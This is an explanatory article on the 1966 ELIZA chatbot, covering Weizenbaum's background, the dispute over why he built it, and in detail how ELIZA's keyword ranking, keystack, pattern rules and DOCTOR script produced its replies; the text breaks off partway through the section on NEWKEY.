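# ELIZA, the 1966 chatbot: how it worked, why it seemed human, and how later chatbots compare

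## What was ELIZA, and what was it built for?

ELIZA was a computer program that held typed conversations in ordinary English. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it between 1964 and 1966. The program searched the user's input for a word that had rules attached, applied one of those rules, and typed back the result, often the user's own sentence with the pronouns swapped. Histories of computing usually call it the first chatbot, though that word only appeared in the 1990s. Some users believed a human was answering them. Researchers still compare later chatbots with it.

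A sample conversation in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) opens with a user, apparently a young woman, typing "Men are all alike." The program replied IN WHAT WAY (it typed in capitals and left out question marks). When she complained that they were always bugging "us" about something or other, it asked whether she could think of a specific example. Then she typed "Well, my boyfriend made me come here," and it replied YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. The words "alike" and "always" triggered the first two replies, which are stock phrases. The program made the third from her own sentence by dropping "Well" and changing "my" and "me" to "your" and "you", without any representation of what a boyfriend is.

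### A typewriter on a shared computer

Weizenbaum worked on practical software before he turned to programs that could converse. He fled Nazi Germany with his family as a teenager, served the US Army as a meteorologist during the Second World War, and in the 1950s worked for General Electric, where he helped create a system that processed bank checks automatically. He joined MIT as a visiting professor in 1963, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. By then he knew two people who used computers to model the mind, Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist interested in neurosis and paranoia, and Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

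In the same year, Weizenbaum published SLIP, the Symmetric List Processor, which ELIZA depends on throughout. A list is a chain of items that can grow or shrink while a program runs, and any item can be another list. Lists suit language because a sentence is a list of words, and a rule can be a list that holds a pattern followed by possible replies. Fortran, the usual language for scientific calculation, had no such lists. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) describes two languages that did. The older one, IPL, was ugly to write and slow to run. Lisp, which John McCarthy had designed around lists, was elegant, but programmers had to learn it from scratch. Weizenbaum instead wrote a set of functions that a Fortran programmer could call from an ordinary program. He compared this to adding vocabulary to a language one already speaks. For ELIZA he used SLIP inside another general-purpose language,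 MAD (the Michigan Algorithm Decoder), and historians call the combination MAD-SLIP.

ELIZA ran on an IBM 7094 under CTSS, which *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) calls the world's first time-sharing system. A time-sharing computer switches among several users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. Each user sat at a typewriter, possibly a long way from the computer. To talk to ELIZA, a user typed a statement and then two carriage returns, which handed control to the program, and the reply was printed on the same typewriter. Users couldn't type question marks, because the system treated them as a command to delete the line. The wait for a reply depended on how many other people were using the computer, but Weizenbaum reported that it never became truly intolerable.

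Most programmers of the time handed in a deck of punched cards and came back later for a printout, so they could not converse with their programs. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes ELIZA as the first language program designed explicitly for interaction with people, though other programs already accepted English. One looked up answers in a database, and another, Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, solved algebra problems stated in words. Those programs took a question and returned an answer, whereas ELIZA's users could reply to its last remark and continue the exchange for as long as they liked.

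### One program and many scripts

The rules for "alike" and "always" are in a script, a separate file that ELIZA reads when it starts. Weizenbaum classed a script as data, separate from the program that reads it. With a different script, the same program can hold a different conversation, even in another language. Welsh and German scripts existed by the time he published. The boyfriend conversation used a script called DOCTOR, which makes ELIZA respond roughly as a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school would. Weizenbaum chose this role because therapists can act as if they know almost nothing about the world.

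In a second paper, from 1967 and mainly about context, he offered two ways to think about the division, both quoted by Shrager (2021) in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*. The script can be seen as a program and ELIZA as its interpreter, the software that carries out its instructions, or ELIZA can be seen as an actor who depends on a script for lines. The interpreter comparison is more exact, and it explains how the main program could be only about 230 lines long. The script contained the particular things ELIZA could reply to and nearly all the words it replied with.

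Most people have nonetheless used "ELIZA" to mean ELIZA running DOCTOR, because of how the program was published and copied. In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum printed the DOCTOR script in full but described the program only in prose, so anyone who wanted a working copy had to write one. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the consulting company Bolt Beranek and Newman, did so in Lisp soon after publication, and his version spread with Lisp across the ARPANET, the network that preceded the internet. In 1977 the magazine *Creative Computing* printed a version in BASIC, the language of the first home computers. It ran to a couple of pages, and hobbyists typed it in, altered it and passed it on. Its author was Shrager, who now curates ELIZAGEN, a website on the program's history. The site also holds a 1975 Lisp version from the University of Pennsylvania, whose author wrote the script directly into the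 code, removing the division between program and script. Weizenbaum's own code stayed in his papers at MIT, where Shrager and an archivist found it in 2021.

The division also explains the name. A user could type EDIT to pause the conversation and change the script. When the changes were done, ELIZA typed START and continued under the new rules. Because a "teacher" could gradually improve the program's speech this way, Weizenbaum named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess. He added that the relation of appearance to reality remained "in the domain of the playwright." Berry and Marino (2024), in *Reading ELIZA*, think the more direct source was *My Fair Lady*, the 1964 film musical based on the play. The date fits, but Weizenbaum's explanations in 1966 and 1967 mention only *Pygmalion*. The comparison could mislead,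 because Shaw's Eliza learns by listening, whereas a person had to write each of the program's improvements into the script. Weizenbaum hoped for a later program that would learn from the people it talked with.

Berry, Ciston and six colleagues (2025) count at least five major versions of ELIZA, which they label 1965a, 1965b, 1966, 1967 and 1968+. The 1966 version is the one in Weizenbaum's paper. Versions from 1967 onward included another language, OPL (Open-ended Programming Language), which let ELIZA run several scripts at once, pass information between them and change them during a conversation. No one has found the source code of these later versions, so the evidence for them comes from progress reports and user documentation, including a manual for script writers that Paul Hayward of MIT wrote in 1968. The same eight people wrote *Inventing ELIZA*, a history that MIT Press published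 in July 2026. It prints the rediscovered code beside scripts that had been missing for decades, according to Killscreen's *James Gleick Reviews Inventing ELIZA in the New York Review* (2026).

ELIZA also had scripts besides DOCTOR. ARITHM tutored arithmetic, and psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used YAPYAP. SPACKS dealt with the poet Barry Spacks's writing about the Belsen concentration camp, and another script parodied Richard Nixon. Most of these probably came after Weizenbaum's January 1966 paper on ELIZA, in which he wrote that the only serious scripts in existence were of the psychotherapist kind.

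### The dispute over purpose

Weizenbaum's purpose in building ELIZA is less clear than how the program worked. Popular accounts mostly treat it as an attempt to build a talking machine. Smithsonian magazine says his goal was "to demonstrate technical capacity, not to illuminate human reaction to it." *This 1960s Chatbot Was a Precursor to AI* (Korducki, 2025) says he developed it to mimic simple psychotherapy exchanges. Both accounts are close to the one in *Machines Who Think* (1979), Pamela McCorduck's history of artificial intelligence based on interviews with Weizenbaum and others, which says ELIZA was supposed to simulate, or caricature, a therapist talking with a patient.

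Kent Pitman, a Lisp programmer who took Weizenbaum's introductory course at MIT in the late 1970s, says in a recollection on ELIZAGEN that the original ELIZA was meant to be simple, to show how smart even a tiny program could seem. He thinks that elaborate later versions, including his own, missed this. In his view, the lesson was how easily people get confused, and a cleverer program only confuses them more effectively.

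Shrager goes further, arguing that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research into how people interpret a machine's conversation, not as a chatbot. On his account, DOCTOR was a demonstration that became famous instead of the platform. His evidence includes the 1966 paper's title, which calls ELIZA a program "For the Study of Natural Language Communication Between Man And Machine", and an unpublished outline that MIT's archivists helped his group find. The outline, signed by Weizenbaum and apparently intended to accompany the paper, describes planned experiments with ELIZA on misunderstanding and how speakers repair it. Its first page is about people who feel that their partner has understood them when the partner has grasped only a fragment of what they said.

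The 1966 paper does propose research of this kind. Weizenbaum wanted to let subjects believe that a person at another typewriter was answering them, and to study how a script must be written to sustain that belief for a long time. He also proposed degrading ELIZA's performance step by step to find the point at which subjects stopped believing. He asked what difference the opening instructions make, and what subjects would conclude about the machine if they knew from the start that it was one. These plans are hard to reconcile with the claim that human reactions were no part of his goal. The psychotherapy account is also hard to reconcile with the paper, because he called the therapist script an example and warned that it might "run away with what it is supposed to illustrate."

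But Weizenbaum spent about a paragraph on the experiments and reported no results. His abstract names five "fundamental technical problems", among them finding the important word in a sentence, choosing a rule for it and editing the script. Most of the paper is about how ELIZA handles them. He also described a future program that would store facts about the world, build up a picture of its user's beliefs and notice contradictions in them. He hoped it would make an interesting and even useful conversation partner, which he would have had little reason to want if he were only after an instrument for studying people. So the paper also gives some support to the "technical capacity" view, and Shrager's claim that ELIZA was "not intended as a chatbot at all" is too strong.

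The journal received the paper in September 1965. By then ELIZA was already running, and the paper mentions that some subjects had been very hard to convince that it was not human. If the outline was written to go with the paper, it dates from the same period. Both documents are therefore good evidence of what Weizenbaum wanted to do with ELIZA once he had it, but weaker evidence of why he started building it.

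A little earlier evidence shows that Weizenbaum was interested in the observer before he built ELIZA. In 1962 he published a two-page article in the trade magazine *Datamation* called "How to make a computer appear intelligent", about a simple method for playing the board game gomoku. It opens with a sour joke about artificial intelligence. He wrote that anyone who writes such a program is "clearly setting out to fool some observers for some time", and that success can be scored by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they take to catch on. This reads as satire, not a research plan, but the quantity is close to the one he seriously proposed to measure four years later. In his 1963 paper on SLIP, he also wrote that some of its features came from trying to build a tool for behavioral scientists, and he thanked Colby for support.

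Weizenbaum's later statements divide in a similar way. When he explained the therapist to McCorduck, he talked about cocktail parties, where people keep up their end of a conversation they only half follow. He thought serious discussion required this too, and he didn't consider it cheating. This is nearly the opening theme of the unpublished outline, so the interview supports Shrager's account more strongly than McCorduck's own summary does. In 1984 he told the *St. Petersburg Times* that people had "instantly misunderstood" ELIZA as the dawn of computerized psychiatry, which he detested. This is further evidence against the psychotherapy account, but it doesn't help decide between the others.

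In 1976, Weizenbaum wrote that he "had not realized" how powerfully a short exposure to a simple program could delude quite normal people, and that this insight led him to attach new importance to how people relate to computers. This counts against Shrager's thesis that Weizenbaum developed ELIZA because he was already afraid of such misreadings. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Weizenbaum could have expected people to overrate a game-playing program without expecting a conversation to delude them. Still, ELIZA seems more likely to have caused his fear than to have been built because of it.

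Looser descriptions of ELIZA fit the record better. *Why Computers Still Can't Chat* (Suchman, 2026) calls it a "provocative probe into human-machine communication", and *The First Chatbot's Multiple Personalities* (Ciston, 2026) calls it an experiment in human-machine interaction. Weizenbaum seems to have built a general program for conversation out of an engineer's interest in text and an older curiosity about what makes a machine look clever. By 1965 he could see that it would let him study the people who used it.

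Weizenbaum never ran those experiments. Psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital came closer to doing so. They valued ELIZA because it kept one side of a conversation constant while they examined the other, although they were studying communication in general, not how people interpret machines. At MIT, Hayward and his colleagues adapted ELIZA for teaching.

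## How does ELIZA choose which word to answer?

ELIZA reads every input the same way, whatever the script. It goes through the words once, from left to right, and looks each one up in a dictionary it built from the script at startup. It replaces some words, lists a few as keywords it could answer, and ignores most. At the end it has one phrase from the input and a list of the keywords in that phrase, and it tries to answer the keyword at the top of the list.

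The first technical problem Weizenbaum listed was identifying the "most important" keyword (the quotation marks are his). ELIZA cannot judge what matters in a sentence, so its choice depends on numbers that the script's writer assigned to words in advance and on the order in which the words appear. The order sometimes overrides the numbers.

### Looking up each word

A keyword limits the patterns that ELIZA has to try. If ELIZA finds YOU in a sentence, it only needs the patterns listed under YOU. DOCTOR contains dozens of patterns, and most can only match a sentence containing a particular word, so testing them all on every input would waste time. Time mattered because the IBM 7094 had a clock speed of around 450 kHz, according to Lane and colleagues, and CTSS let about 30 people use it at once.

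The lookup itself can be slow, though. Weizenbaum observed that "almost none of the words in any given sentence" are in the dictionary. If the dictionary were a plain list of 50 keywords, a program could stop searching as soon as it found a match, but it would have to check all 50 to establish that a word was missing, so the most common case would also be the slowest.

Weizenbaum avoided this by hashing. A hash function is a calculation that always turns the same word into the same number. ELIZA's hash function gave a number of seven binary digits, which has 128 possible values, and the dictionary had a numbered slot for each. The word "always", for example, gives 14, so when ELIZA read the script, it put the entry for ALWAYS, with all its rules, in slot 14. Keywords that gave the same number shared a slot.

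When a user types a word, ELIZA does the same calculation and looks only in the slot with that number. If the slot is empty, the word can't be a keyword, and ELIZA skips it without any comparisons. Otherwise, ELIZA compares the word with whatever is in the slot. Weizenbaum's largest dictionary had about 50 keywords, and no slot held more than two, so a word needed at most two comparisons. Because most slots were empty, ELIZA could often rule out an ordinary word faster than it could find a keyword.

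The recovered code, which is slightly older than the published description, has only 32 slots. It also has a weakness that the paper does not mention. The computer stored six characters in each unit of memory, and the code selects a candidate keyword by its first six letters alone. It then checks the full word, but if the check fails, it stops without trying the next entry in the slot. According to annotations to Weizenbaum's code, keywords must therefore differ in their first six letters. With a script that lists COMPUTER before COMPUTERS, as the published one does, this version would never recognize the plural.

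### Replacing words during the scan

During this pass, ELIZA also replaces any word whose dictionary entry gives a substitute, as soon as it finds the word. In DOCTOR, most replacements swap first and second person, so I becomes YOU, MY becomes YOUR, and YOU becomes I. Others standardize the input, so DONT becomes DON'T and DAD becomes FATHER. The scan has already moved past the new word, so ELIZA doesn't turn YOUR back into MY.

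Some entries only replace one word with another. MYSELF becomes YOURSELF, but ELIZA doesn't list it as a keyword because its entry has no rules for building a reply. MY has both a replacement and rules, so ELIZA changes the word and also lists MY as a keyword. PERHAPS has rules but no replacement. The entry for FATHER holds only a tag that marks it as a family word, which other keywords' patterns can match.

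These replacements ignore grammar. "You are very helpful" becomes I ARE VERY HELPFUL, and "I love you" becomes YOU LOVE I. ELIZA finds keywords in the words the user typed, but Weizenbaum wrote the patterns to match the text after the replacements. The patterns under the keyword MY, for example, all contain YOUR. One pattern under I matches YOU followed later by I, and ELIZA uses it to turn YOU LOVE I into PERHAPS IN YOUR FANTASY WE LOVE EACH OTHER.

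### Cutting the input down to one phrase

ELIZA keeps only the first phrase that contains a keyword with rules, using commas and periods to mark where phrases end. If it reaches a comma or period before finding such a keyword, it deletes everything up to and including the mark and continues with what follows. Once it has found one, it deletes the next comma or period and everything after it, and stops reading.

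ELIZA's reply can depend on whether a keyword appears before the first comma. If a user typed "Well, my father is ill", DOCTOR's first reply would be TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY. WELL is not a keyword, so ELIZA drops it at the comma and goes on to find MY. If the user typed "Yes, my father is ill", the reply would be YOU SEEM QUITE POSITIVE. YES is a keyword, so ELIZA stops reading at the comma and never reaches the words about the father.

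The 1966 paper lists only the comma and the period as delimiters. The recovered code has a third, the word BUT, which it treats the same way. Berry (2024), in *ELIZA Version Variation*, dates the addition to 1965, citing flowcharts in the MIT archive that describe an earlier version with only the two punctuation marks. He concludes that the 1966 program must also have had BUT, because the paper's sample conversation could not be reproduced correctly without it.

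In the published conversation, the user types "You are not very aggressive", followed by "but" and her suspicion that ELIZA would rather she didn't notice. ELIZA replies "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM NOT VERY AGGRESSIVE". The pattern behind this reply copies everything after "are", so if ELIZA had read past "but", the reply would have continued with "BUT YOU THINK I DON'T WANT YOU TO NOTICE THAT". The transcript alone would be weak evidence that ELIZA stopped at "but", because Weizenbaum may have tidied the conversation for print. But the older code already contains the test for "but", and he had little reason to remove it. He probably just left it out of his description.

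### Ranks

The surviving phrase may still contain several keywords. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me", in which both "I" and "everybody" can be keywords. If ELIZA answered the first one, it would reply with something like "You say you know everybody laughed at you." Weizenbaum thought the important part began with "everybody". He argued that people who say "everybody", "always" or "nobody" usually have some specific person or event in mind. If the script ranks "everybody" above "I", ELIZA can reply "Who in particular are you thinking of".

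The published script does rank the keywords this way, although its first reply would be "REALLY, EVERYBODY", which is blunter than the one in Weizenbaum's example. The ranks in DOCTOR are as follows.

| Rank | Keywords |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | COMPUTER, COMPUTERS, MACHINE, MACHINES |
| 15 | NAME |
| 10 | ALIKE, LIKE, SAME |
| 5 | REMEMBER |
| 4 | DREAMED, DREAMT |
| 3 | DREAM, DREAMS, IF |
| 2 | EVERYBODY, EVERYONE, MY, NOBODY, NOONE, WAS |
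| 1 | ALWAYS |
| 0 | all others, including I, YOU, YES, NO, WHAT and PERHAPS |

Only the order of the ranks matters. COMPUTER has a rank of 50, but ELIZA would choose it over the same words if its rank were 16. I and YOU have no rank, which makes sense because they appear in many sentences and indicate little about the topic.

Weizenbaum seems to have chosen at least some ranks by trial and error. Anthony Hay, a programmer who has studied and rebuilt ELIZA, compared the published script with two earlier drafts from the archive. Hay (2024) found that only two keywords in the earliest draft, MY and WAS, had a different rank in another version. The 1966 paper also gives MY two different ranks, 5 in a sample entry in the main text and 2 in the script in the appendix.

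Lane and colleagues showed how rank affects replies in the recovered program. They added a new keyword, HI, with no rank and a reply made of GOODBYE and the rest of the user's sentence. When they typed "hi to all my friends", ELIZA replied YOUR FRIENDS, because MY outranked HI. After they raised HI's rank to 9, ELIZA answered the same sentence with GOODBYE TO ALL YOUR FRIENDS.

If ELIZA has already found a keyword when it reaches a comma, it ignores the rest of the sentence, even if a higher-ranked keyword follows. "I was late because my computer broke down" would get the reply DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU, since COMPUTER outranks everything else in the sentence. "I was late, my computer broke down" would get WERE YOU REALLY, because ELIZA finds I and WAS before the comma and deletes everything after it.

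### The keystack

The recovered code stores only one keyword at a time, replacing it whenever it finds a higher-ranked one. The 1966 version keeps them all in a list that Weizenbaum called the keystack. It needs the list because a rule can use an instruction called NEWKEY to skip the current keyword and pass the input to the next one. Hay dates NEWKEY to between March 1965, the date of the recovered code, and September, when the journal received the paper.

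ELIZA builds the keystack as it scans the input, comparing the rank of each new keyword with the highest rank so far. If the new rank is higher, ELIZA puts the keyword on top of the stack. If it is equal or lower, ELIZA puts the keyword at the bottom. So when two keywords tie for the highest rank, ELIZA answers the one that came first.

The whole reading procedure, with BUT included, fits in a few lines:

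```
stack = empty
highest = 0

for each word in the input, from left to right:
    if the word is a comma, a period or BUT:
        if the stack is empty:
            delete the text up to and including this word
        else:
            delete this word and everything after it
            stop reading
    else if the word is in the dictionary:
        if its entry has a replacement:
            put the replacement into the text
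        if its entry has rules:
            if its rank > highest:
                put the keyword on top of the stack
                highest = its rank
            else:
                put the keyword at the bottom of the stack

if the stack is empty:
    reply without a keyword
else:
    try the rules of the keyword on top
```

This procedure guarantees that the keyword on top has the highest rank, but it doesn't sort the rest. A keyword goes on top only if it outranks everything before it, so the keywords that ELIZA put on top are in descending order of rank. Below them are all the others, in the order the user typed them. Weizenbaum wrote that the lower part of the stack was nearly sorted and was in any case "in a useful and interesting order", but he didn't explain what made it useful. The method takes little memory or computation, since ELIZA makes one comparison for each keyword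 and has to keep track of only one number.

The order of the keywords below the top one seldom matters. Hay counts five keywords in the published script whose rules use NEWKEY: DREAM, DREAMT, LIKE, REMEMBER and WAS. ELIZA tries the second keyword only when it applies one of these rules, either directly or through another keyword that uses the same rule.

### A sentence that reaches the second keyword

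"Perhaps we remember my father" is a sentence for which the order does matter. With the published ranks, the scan goes like this:

| Word | Dictionary entry | Keystack afterward, top first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PERHAPS | rules, rank 0 | PERHAPS |
| WE | none | PERHAPS |
| REMEMBER | rules, rank 5 | REMEMBER, PERHAPS |
| MY | replacement YOUR; rules, rank 2 | REMEMBER, PERHAPS, MY |
| FATHER | family tag only | REMEMBER, PERHAPS, MY |

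REMEMBER goes on top because its rank of 5 is higher than PERHAPS's 0. MY has a rank of 2, which is lower than 5, so it goes to the bottom, underneath PERHAPS. The text now reads PERHAPS WE REMEMBER YOUR FATHER.

ELIZA tries REMEMBER first. One of its patterns matches only when YOU comes directly before REMEMBER, because ELIZA turns a user's "I remember" into YOU REMEMBER. Another matches DO I REMEMBER, from a user's "do you remember". Weizenbaum provided nothing for "we", so both patterns fail. The last rule under REMEMBER matches any text and contains only NEWKEY, so ELIZA removes REMEMBER from the stack and takes the next keyword, PERHAPS. Its single pattern also matches any text, and at the start of a conversation the reply is YOU DON'T SEEM QUITE CERTAIN.

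ELIZA never gets to MY, although MY outranks PERHAPS. In a sorted stack, MY would have come second. Its first pattern, which requires YOUR and a family word, would have matched and produced the reply TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY. The user can get that reply from the real procedure by moving one word to make "We remember my father perhaps". MY then goes to the bottom of the stack before PERHAPS does, so ELIZA tries MY next when REMEMBER fails. Giving MY the rank of 5 from the paper's sample entry would change nothing, because MY would only tie with REMEMBER and still go to the bottom.

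Readers can check this trace on Hay's reconstruction of ELIZA, which runs the 1966 script in a web browser. Typing an asterisk after a reply displays the steps that produced it. In *Try ELIZA*, the ELIZA Archaeology group says it believes the replies are exactly those the 1966 program would have given. Hay first built his version from the paper, before anyone had found the code, and revised it afterward. Readers can therefore use it to check whether someone has followed the published rules correctly, but not whether the 1966 program followed them in every detail, because the only code found so far is the older version, which has no keystack.

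## How does ELIZA turn a phrase into a reply?

Once ELIZA has chosen a keyword, it tries the patterns listed under that keyword until one fits the phrase. It uses that pattern to split the phrase into numbered parts. ELIZA then takes a template that belongs to the pattern, fills it with some of those parts and prints the result. Weizenbaum called the pattern a decomposition rule and the template a reassembly rule. A decomposition rule and its reassembly rules together form a transformation rule.

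Weizenbaum introduced the method by imagining a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" and understands only "I am". To seem interested, the foreigner can repeat the rest by ear and ask "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" He noted that the same method works on any sentence of the form "I am BLAH", whatever BLAH means.

### Patterns and templates

A longer example in the paper is "It seems that you hate me", of which the foreigner catches only "you" and "me". The pattern for it is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, including none. It cuts the sentence into four parts:

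| Part | Pattern | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | It seems that |
| 2 | YOU | you |
| 3 | 0 | hate |
| 4 | ME | me |

The template is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). ELIZA replaces a number in a template with the part that has that number, so 3 becomes "hate" and the reply is "What makes you think I hate you". The reply leaves out part 1 because the template doesn't contain a 1.

Numbers have a different meaning in patterns. Any number n other than 0 stands for exactly n words, so (0 YOU 1 ME) also matches this sentence, but not "It seems you hate and love me", which has three words between "you" and "me". DOCTOR never uses exact numbers. In *Social Interaction with Computers*, Pruijt (2006) gives an example from his Excel version of ELIZA, with a script that plays a research adviser. The pattern 1 THINK 0 matches only if exactly one word comes before "think", as in "I think gangs are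 the problem", and the template is WHY SHOULD IT BE THAT 3.

A pattern can also accept any word from a list. The first pattern under the keyword I is (0 YOU (*WANT NEED) 0), where the asterisk means either word matches. When Lane and colleagues typed "i want a pony" into the recovered program, it replied WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT A PONY. The words A PONY are part 4, since the word from the list counts as part 3.

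For groups of related words, the script's writer can use a tag instead. DOCTOR's entry for MOTHER gives it the tags NOUN and FAMILY, and (/FAMILY) in a pattern matches any word with the FAMILY tag. Weizenbaum illustrated this with "Consider my aged mother as well as me". Once ELIZA has changed MY to YOUR, the pattern (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0) splits the sentence into CONSIDER, YOUR, AGED, MOTHER and AS WELL AS ME. With the published script, the last part would be AS WELL AS YOU, because ELIZA also changes ME to YOU. One template for this pattern, YOUR 4, would give YOUR MOTHER. Another, WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY 5, suits "my mother takes care of me", but here it would produce WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY AS WELL AS YOU.

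A tag applies only to the words someone has assigned it to. DOCTOR tags eight words as family, including "wife" but not "husband". At the start of a conversation, "my wife is ill" would get the reply TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY, while "my husband is ill" would get YOUR HUSBAND IS ILL.

The 0 has the opposite problem, since it accepts any words. DOCTOR recognizes good news with the pattern (0 YOU ARE 0 (*HAPPY ELATED GLAD BETTER) 0). The middle 0 allows for words like "very", but it also accepts "not", so "I am not happy" would get the reply HOW HAVE I HELPED YOU TO BE HAPPY.

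### Patterns for swapped pronouns

The pattern the paper uses as a teaching example, (0 YOU 0 ME), could never match anything in a conversation with DOCTOR, because the scan swaps the pronouns first. IT SEEMS THAT YOU HATE ME becomes IT SEEMS THAT I HATE YOU, which contains no ME. The published script therefore uses (0 I 0 YOU) and lists it under YOU, the word the user typed.

The teaching template needs no such change, because Weizenbaum wrote it from ELIZA's side of the conversation. It appears word for word in the script as the third of seven templates for this pattern. ELIZA uses WHY DO YOU THINK I 3 YOU first, so its first reply to the example sentence would be WHY DO YOU THINK I HATE YOU.

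A pattern has to match the whole phrase, so most of DOCTOR's patterns end in 0, but this one ends in YOU. If the user typed "It seems that you hate me today", the text would no longer end in YOU and the pattern would fail. ELIZA would then go on to the last pattern under YOU and reply WE WERE DISCUSSING YOU - NOT ME.

### Why the order matters

ELIZA tries the patterns in the order in which the script lists them and uses the first that matches. It doesn't compare them to see which fits best. The entry for YOU has four:

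| Pattern | Templates | What ELIZA does the first time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0 I REMIND YOU OF 0) | 1 | uses the rules of another keyword, DIT |
| (0 I ARE 0) | 4 | WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4 |
| (0 I 0 YOU) | 7 | WHY DO YOU THINK I 3 YOU |
| (0 I 0) | 4 | WE WERE DISCUSSING YOU - NOT ME |

Weizenbaum traced "You are very helpful" through this entry. The scan turns the sentence into I ARE VERY HELPFUL. ELIZA first tries (0 I REMIND YOU OF 0), which fails because REMIND is missing. It then tries (0 I ARE 0), which matches. Part 1 is empty, part 2 is I, part 3 is ARE and part 4 is VERY HELPFUL. ELIZA puts part 4 into the template and prints WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM VERY HELPFUL. The template already contains I AM, so the user never sees the ungrammatical I ARE.

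The second technical problem on Weizenbaum's list was finding the "minimal context" of a keyword. His example was checking whether "are" comes after "you", in which case the user is probably asserting something. The pattern (0 I ARE 0) performs this check. ELIZA examines the words around a keyword only through tests of this sort.

The order of the patterns can change the reply. ELIZA turns "You are afraid of me" into I ARE AFRAID OF YOU, which fits both (0 I ARE 0) and (0 I 0 YOU). In the published order, (0 I ARE 0) comes first, so ELIZA replies WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM AFRAID OF YOU. If the two patterns were swapped, it would reply WHY DO YOU THINK I ARE AFRAID OF YOU.

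The last pattern under YOU, (0 I 0), always matches, because every phrase that reaches this entry contains I. Any pattern below it would never be used. Other entries end with (0), which matches any text. Pruijt had to teach students that order matters when they were adding rules to his research adviser. They had to say where in the list each new rule should go, because a specific pattern below a general one like 0 IS 0 would rarely be used.

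Weizenbaum left it to the script's writer to provide a catch-all pattern, and his own script sometimes lacks one. The entry for CAN has patterns for "can you" and "can I" but none that matches "he can swim". In his paper, Weizenbaum mentions only reporting "a total failure" in such a case. Pruijt's version moves on to the next keyword instead.

### Using every template before repeating one

If ELIZA always used a pattern's first template, users would soon notice. So after using a template, ELIZA stores that template's number in front of the pattern's list of templates. Each time the pattern matches again, ELIZA uses the next template, returning to the first after the last.

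The recovered program does this too. Lane and colleagues typed "your foot itches" and got WHY ARE YOU CONCERNED OVER MY FOOT ITCHES. They then replaced that template with a new one, WORRY ABOUT YOUR OWN 3, and typed "your spoon is too big" to test it. ELIZA replied WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN SPOON IS TOO BIG. When they repeated the sentence, they got ARE YOU WORRIED ABOUT SOMEONE ELSES SPOON IS TOO BIG, then REALLY, MY SPOON IS TOO BIG. The new template appeared only on the fourth try. ELIZA keeps track of which templates it has used by changing its own copy of the script, and when they had it print its rules, the counter appeared as a 1 between the pattern and its templates.

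Each pattern has its own counter. If a user says "You are kind" and an hour later "You are clever", the second remark still gets a different template. A fifth remark of this form would bring back WHAT MAKES YOU THINK, because (0 I ARE 0) has only four templates. The longest lists in DOCTOR, under WHAT and EVERYONE, have nine templates each. A long list under WHAT makes sense because users will probably ask several questions, and the therapist never answers them.

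### Links

Several keywords often need the same replies, so Weizenbaum allowed an entry to point to another one. This saved memory and spared script writers the tedium of copying the rules under each keyword. The whole entry for HOW is (HOW (=WHAT)), which makes ELIZA use the rules under WHAT. WHEN has the same link, so "how", "when" and "what" also share one counter. If a user's first question began with "how" and the next with "when", ELIZA would reply WHY DO YOU ASK and then DOES THAT QUESTION INTEREST YOU.

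DOCTOR has two entries that exist mainly for other entries to link to. ALIKE and SAME link to DIT, which isn't an English word and holds the replies about resemblance, such as IN WHAT WAY. The entries for DEUTSCH, FRANCAIS, ITALIANO and ESPANOL link to XFREMD, which holds the single reply I AM SORRY, I SPEAK ONLY ENGLISH.

A link can also take the place of a single template. The entry for AM has four templates for questions like "Am I sick", starting with DO YOU BELIEVE YOU ARE 4, followed by the link (=WHAT). The fifth time someone asks such a question, ELIZA turns to the rules under WHAT and may reply WHY DO YOU ASK. Hay counts ten entries with such links in the published script.

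Besides adding variety, some of these links direct ELIZA to a more relevant keyword. In "I think you hate me", the keyword I comes first, so it is on top of the stack, but the interesting part is about "you". The script gives FEEL, THINK, BELIEVE and WISH the tag BELIEF, and one pattern under I is (0 YOU 0 (/BELIEF) 0 I 0). It matches YOU THINK I HATE YOU, and its only template is the link (=YOU). ELIZA then tries the patterns under YOU on the same text, finds that (0 I 0 YOU) fits, and replies WHY DO YOU THINK I HATE YOU. It discards the user's "I think", much as it did "It seems that".

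### PRE

A link leaves the text as it was, which is a problem when the other keyword's patterns expect different words. The contraction "you're" should get the same replies as "you are". The scan turns it into I'M, however, and nothing under YOU matches I'M. The instruction PRE solves this by rewriting the text before ELIZA follows the link. The entry for YOU'RE has one pattern, (0 I'M 0), and one template:

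```
(PRE (I ARE 3) (=YOU))
```

For "You're very helpful", part 3 is VERY HELPFUL, so ELIZA changes the text to I ARE VERY HELPFUL. It then applies the rules under YOU, just as it would for "You are very helpful". The entry for I'M works the same way and links to I. ELIZA drops anything before the contraction, so "Sometimes you're very helpful" would lead to the same reply.

The main text of the 1966 paper prints this template with I AM 3, but the script in the appendix has I ARE 3. The ungrammatical version is correct because the script's pattern under YOU is (0 I ARE 0). I AM VERY HELPFUL would match only the catch-all pattern, so ELIZA would answer a compliment with WE WERE DISCUSSING YOU - NOT ME.

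### NEWKEY

Weizenbaum pointed out that NEWKEY, which passes the input to the next keyword on the keystack, lets a script test for key phrases as well as single words. For example, the "like" in "you are like my father" signals a comparison, which a therapist might ask about, while the "like" in "I like my job" is an ordinary verb. LIKE has a rank of 10, so it goes above nearly every other keyword on the keystack in either sentence.

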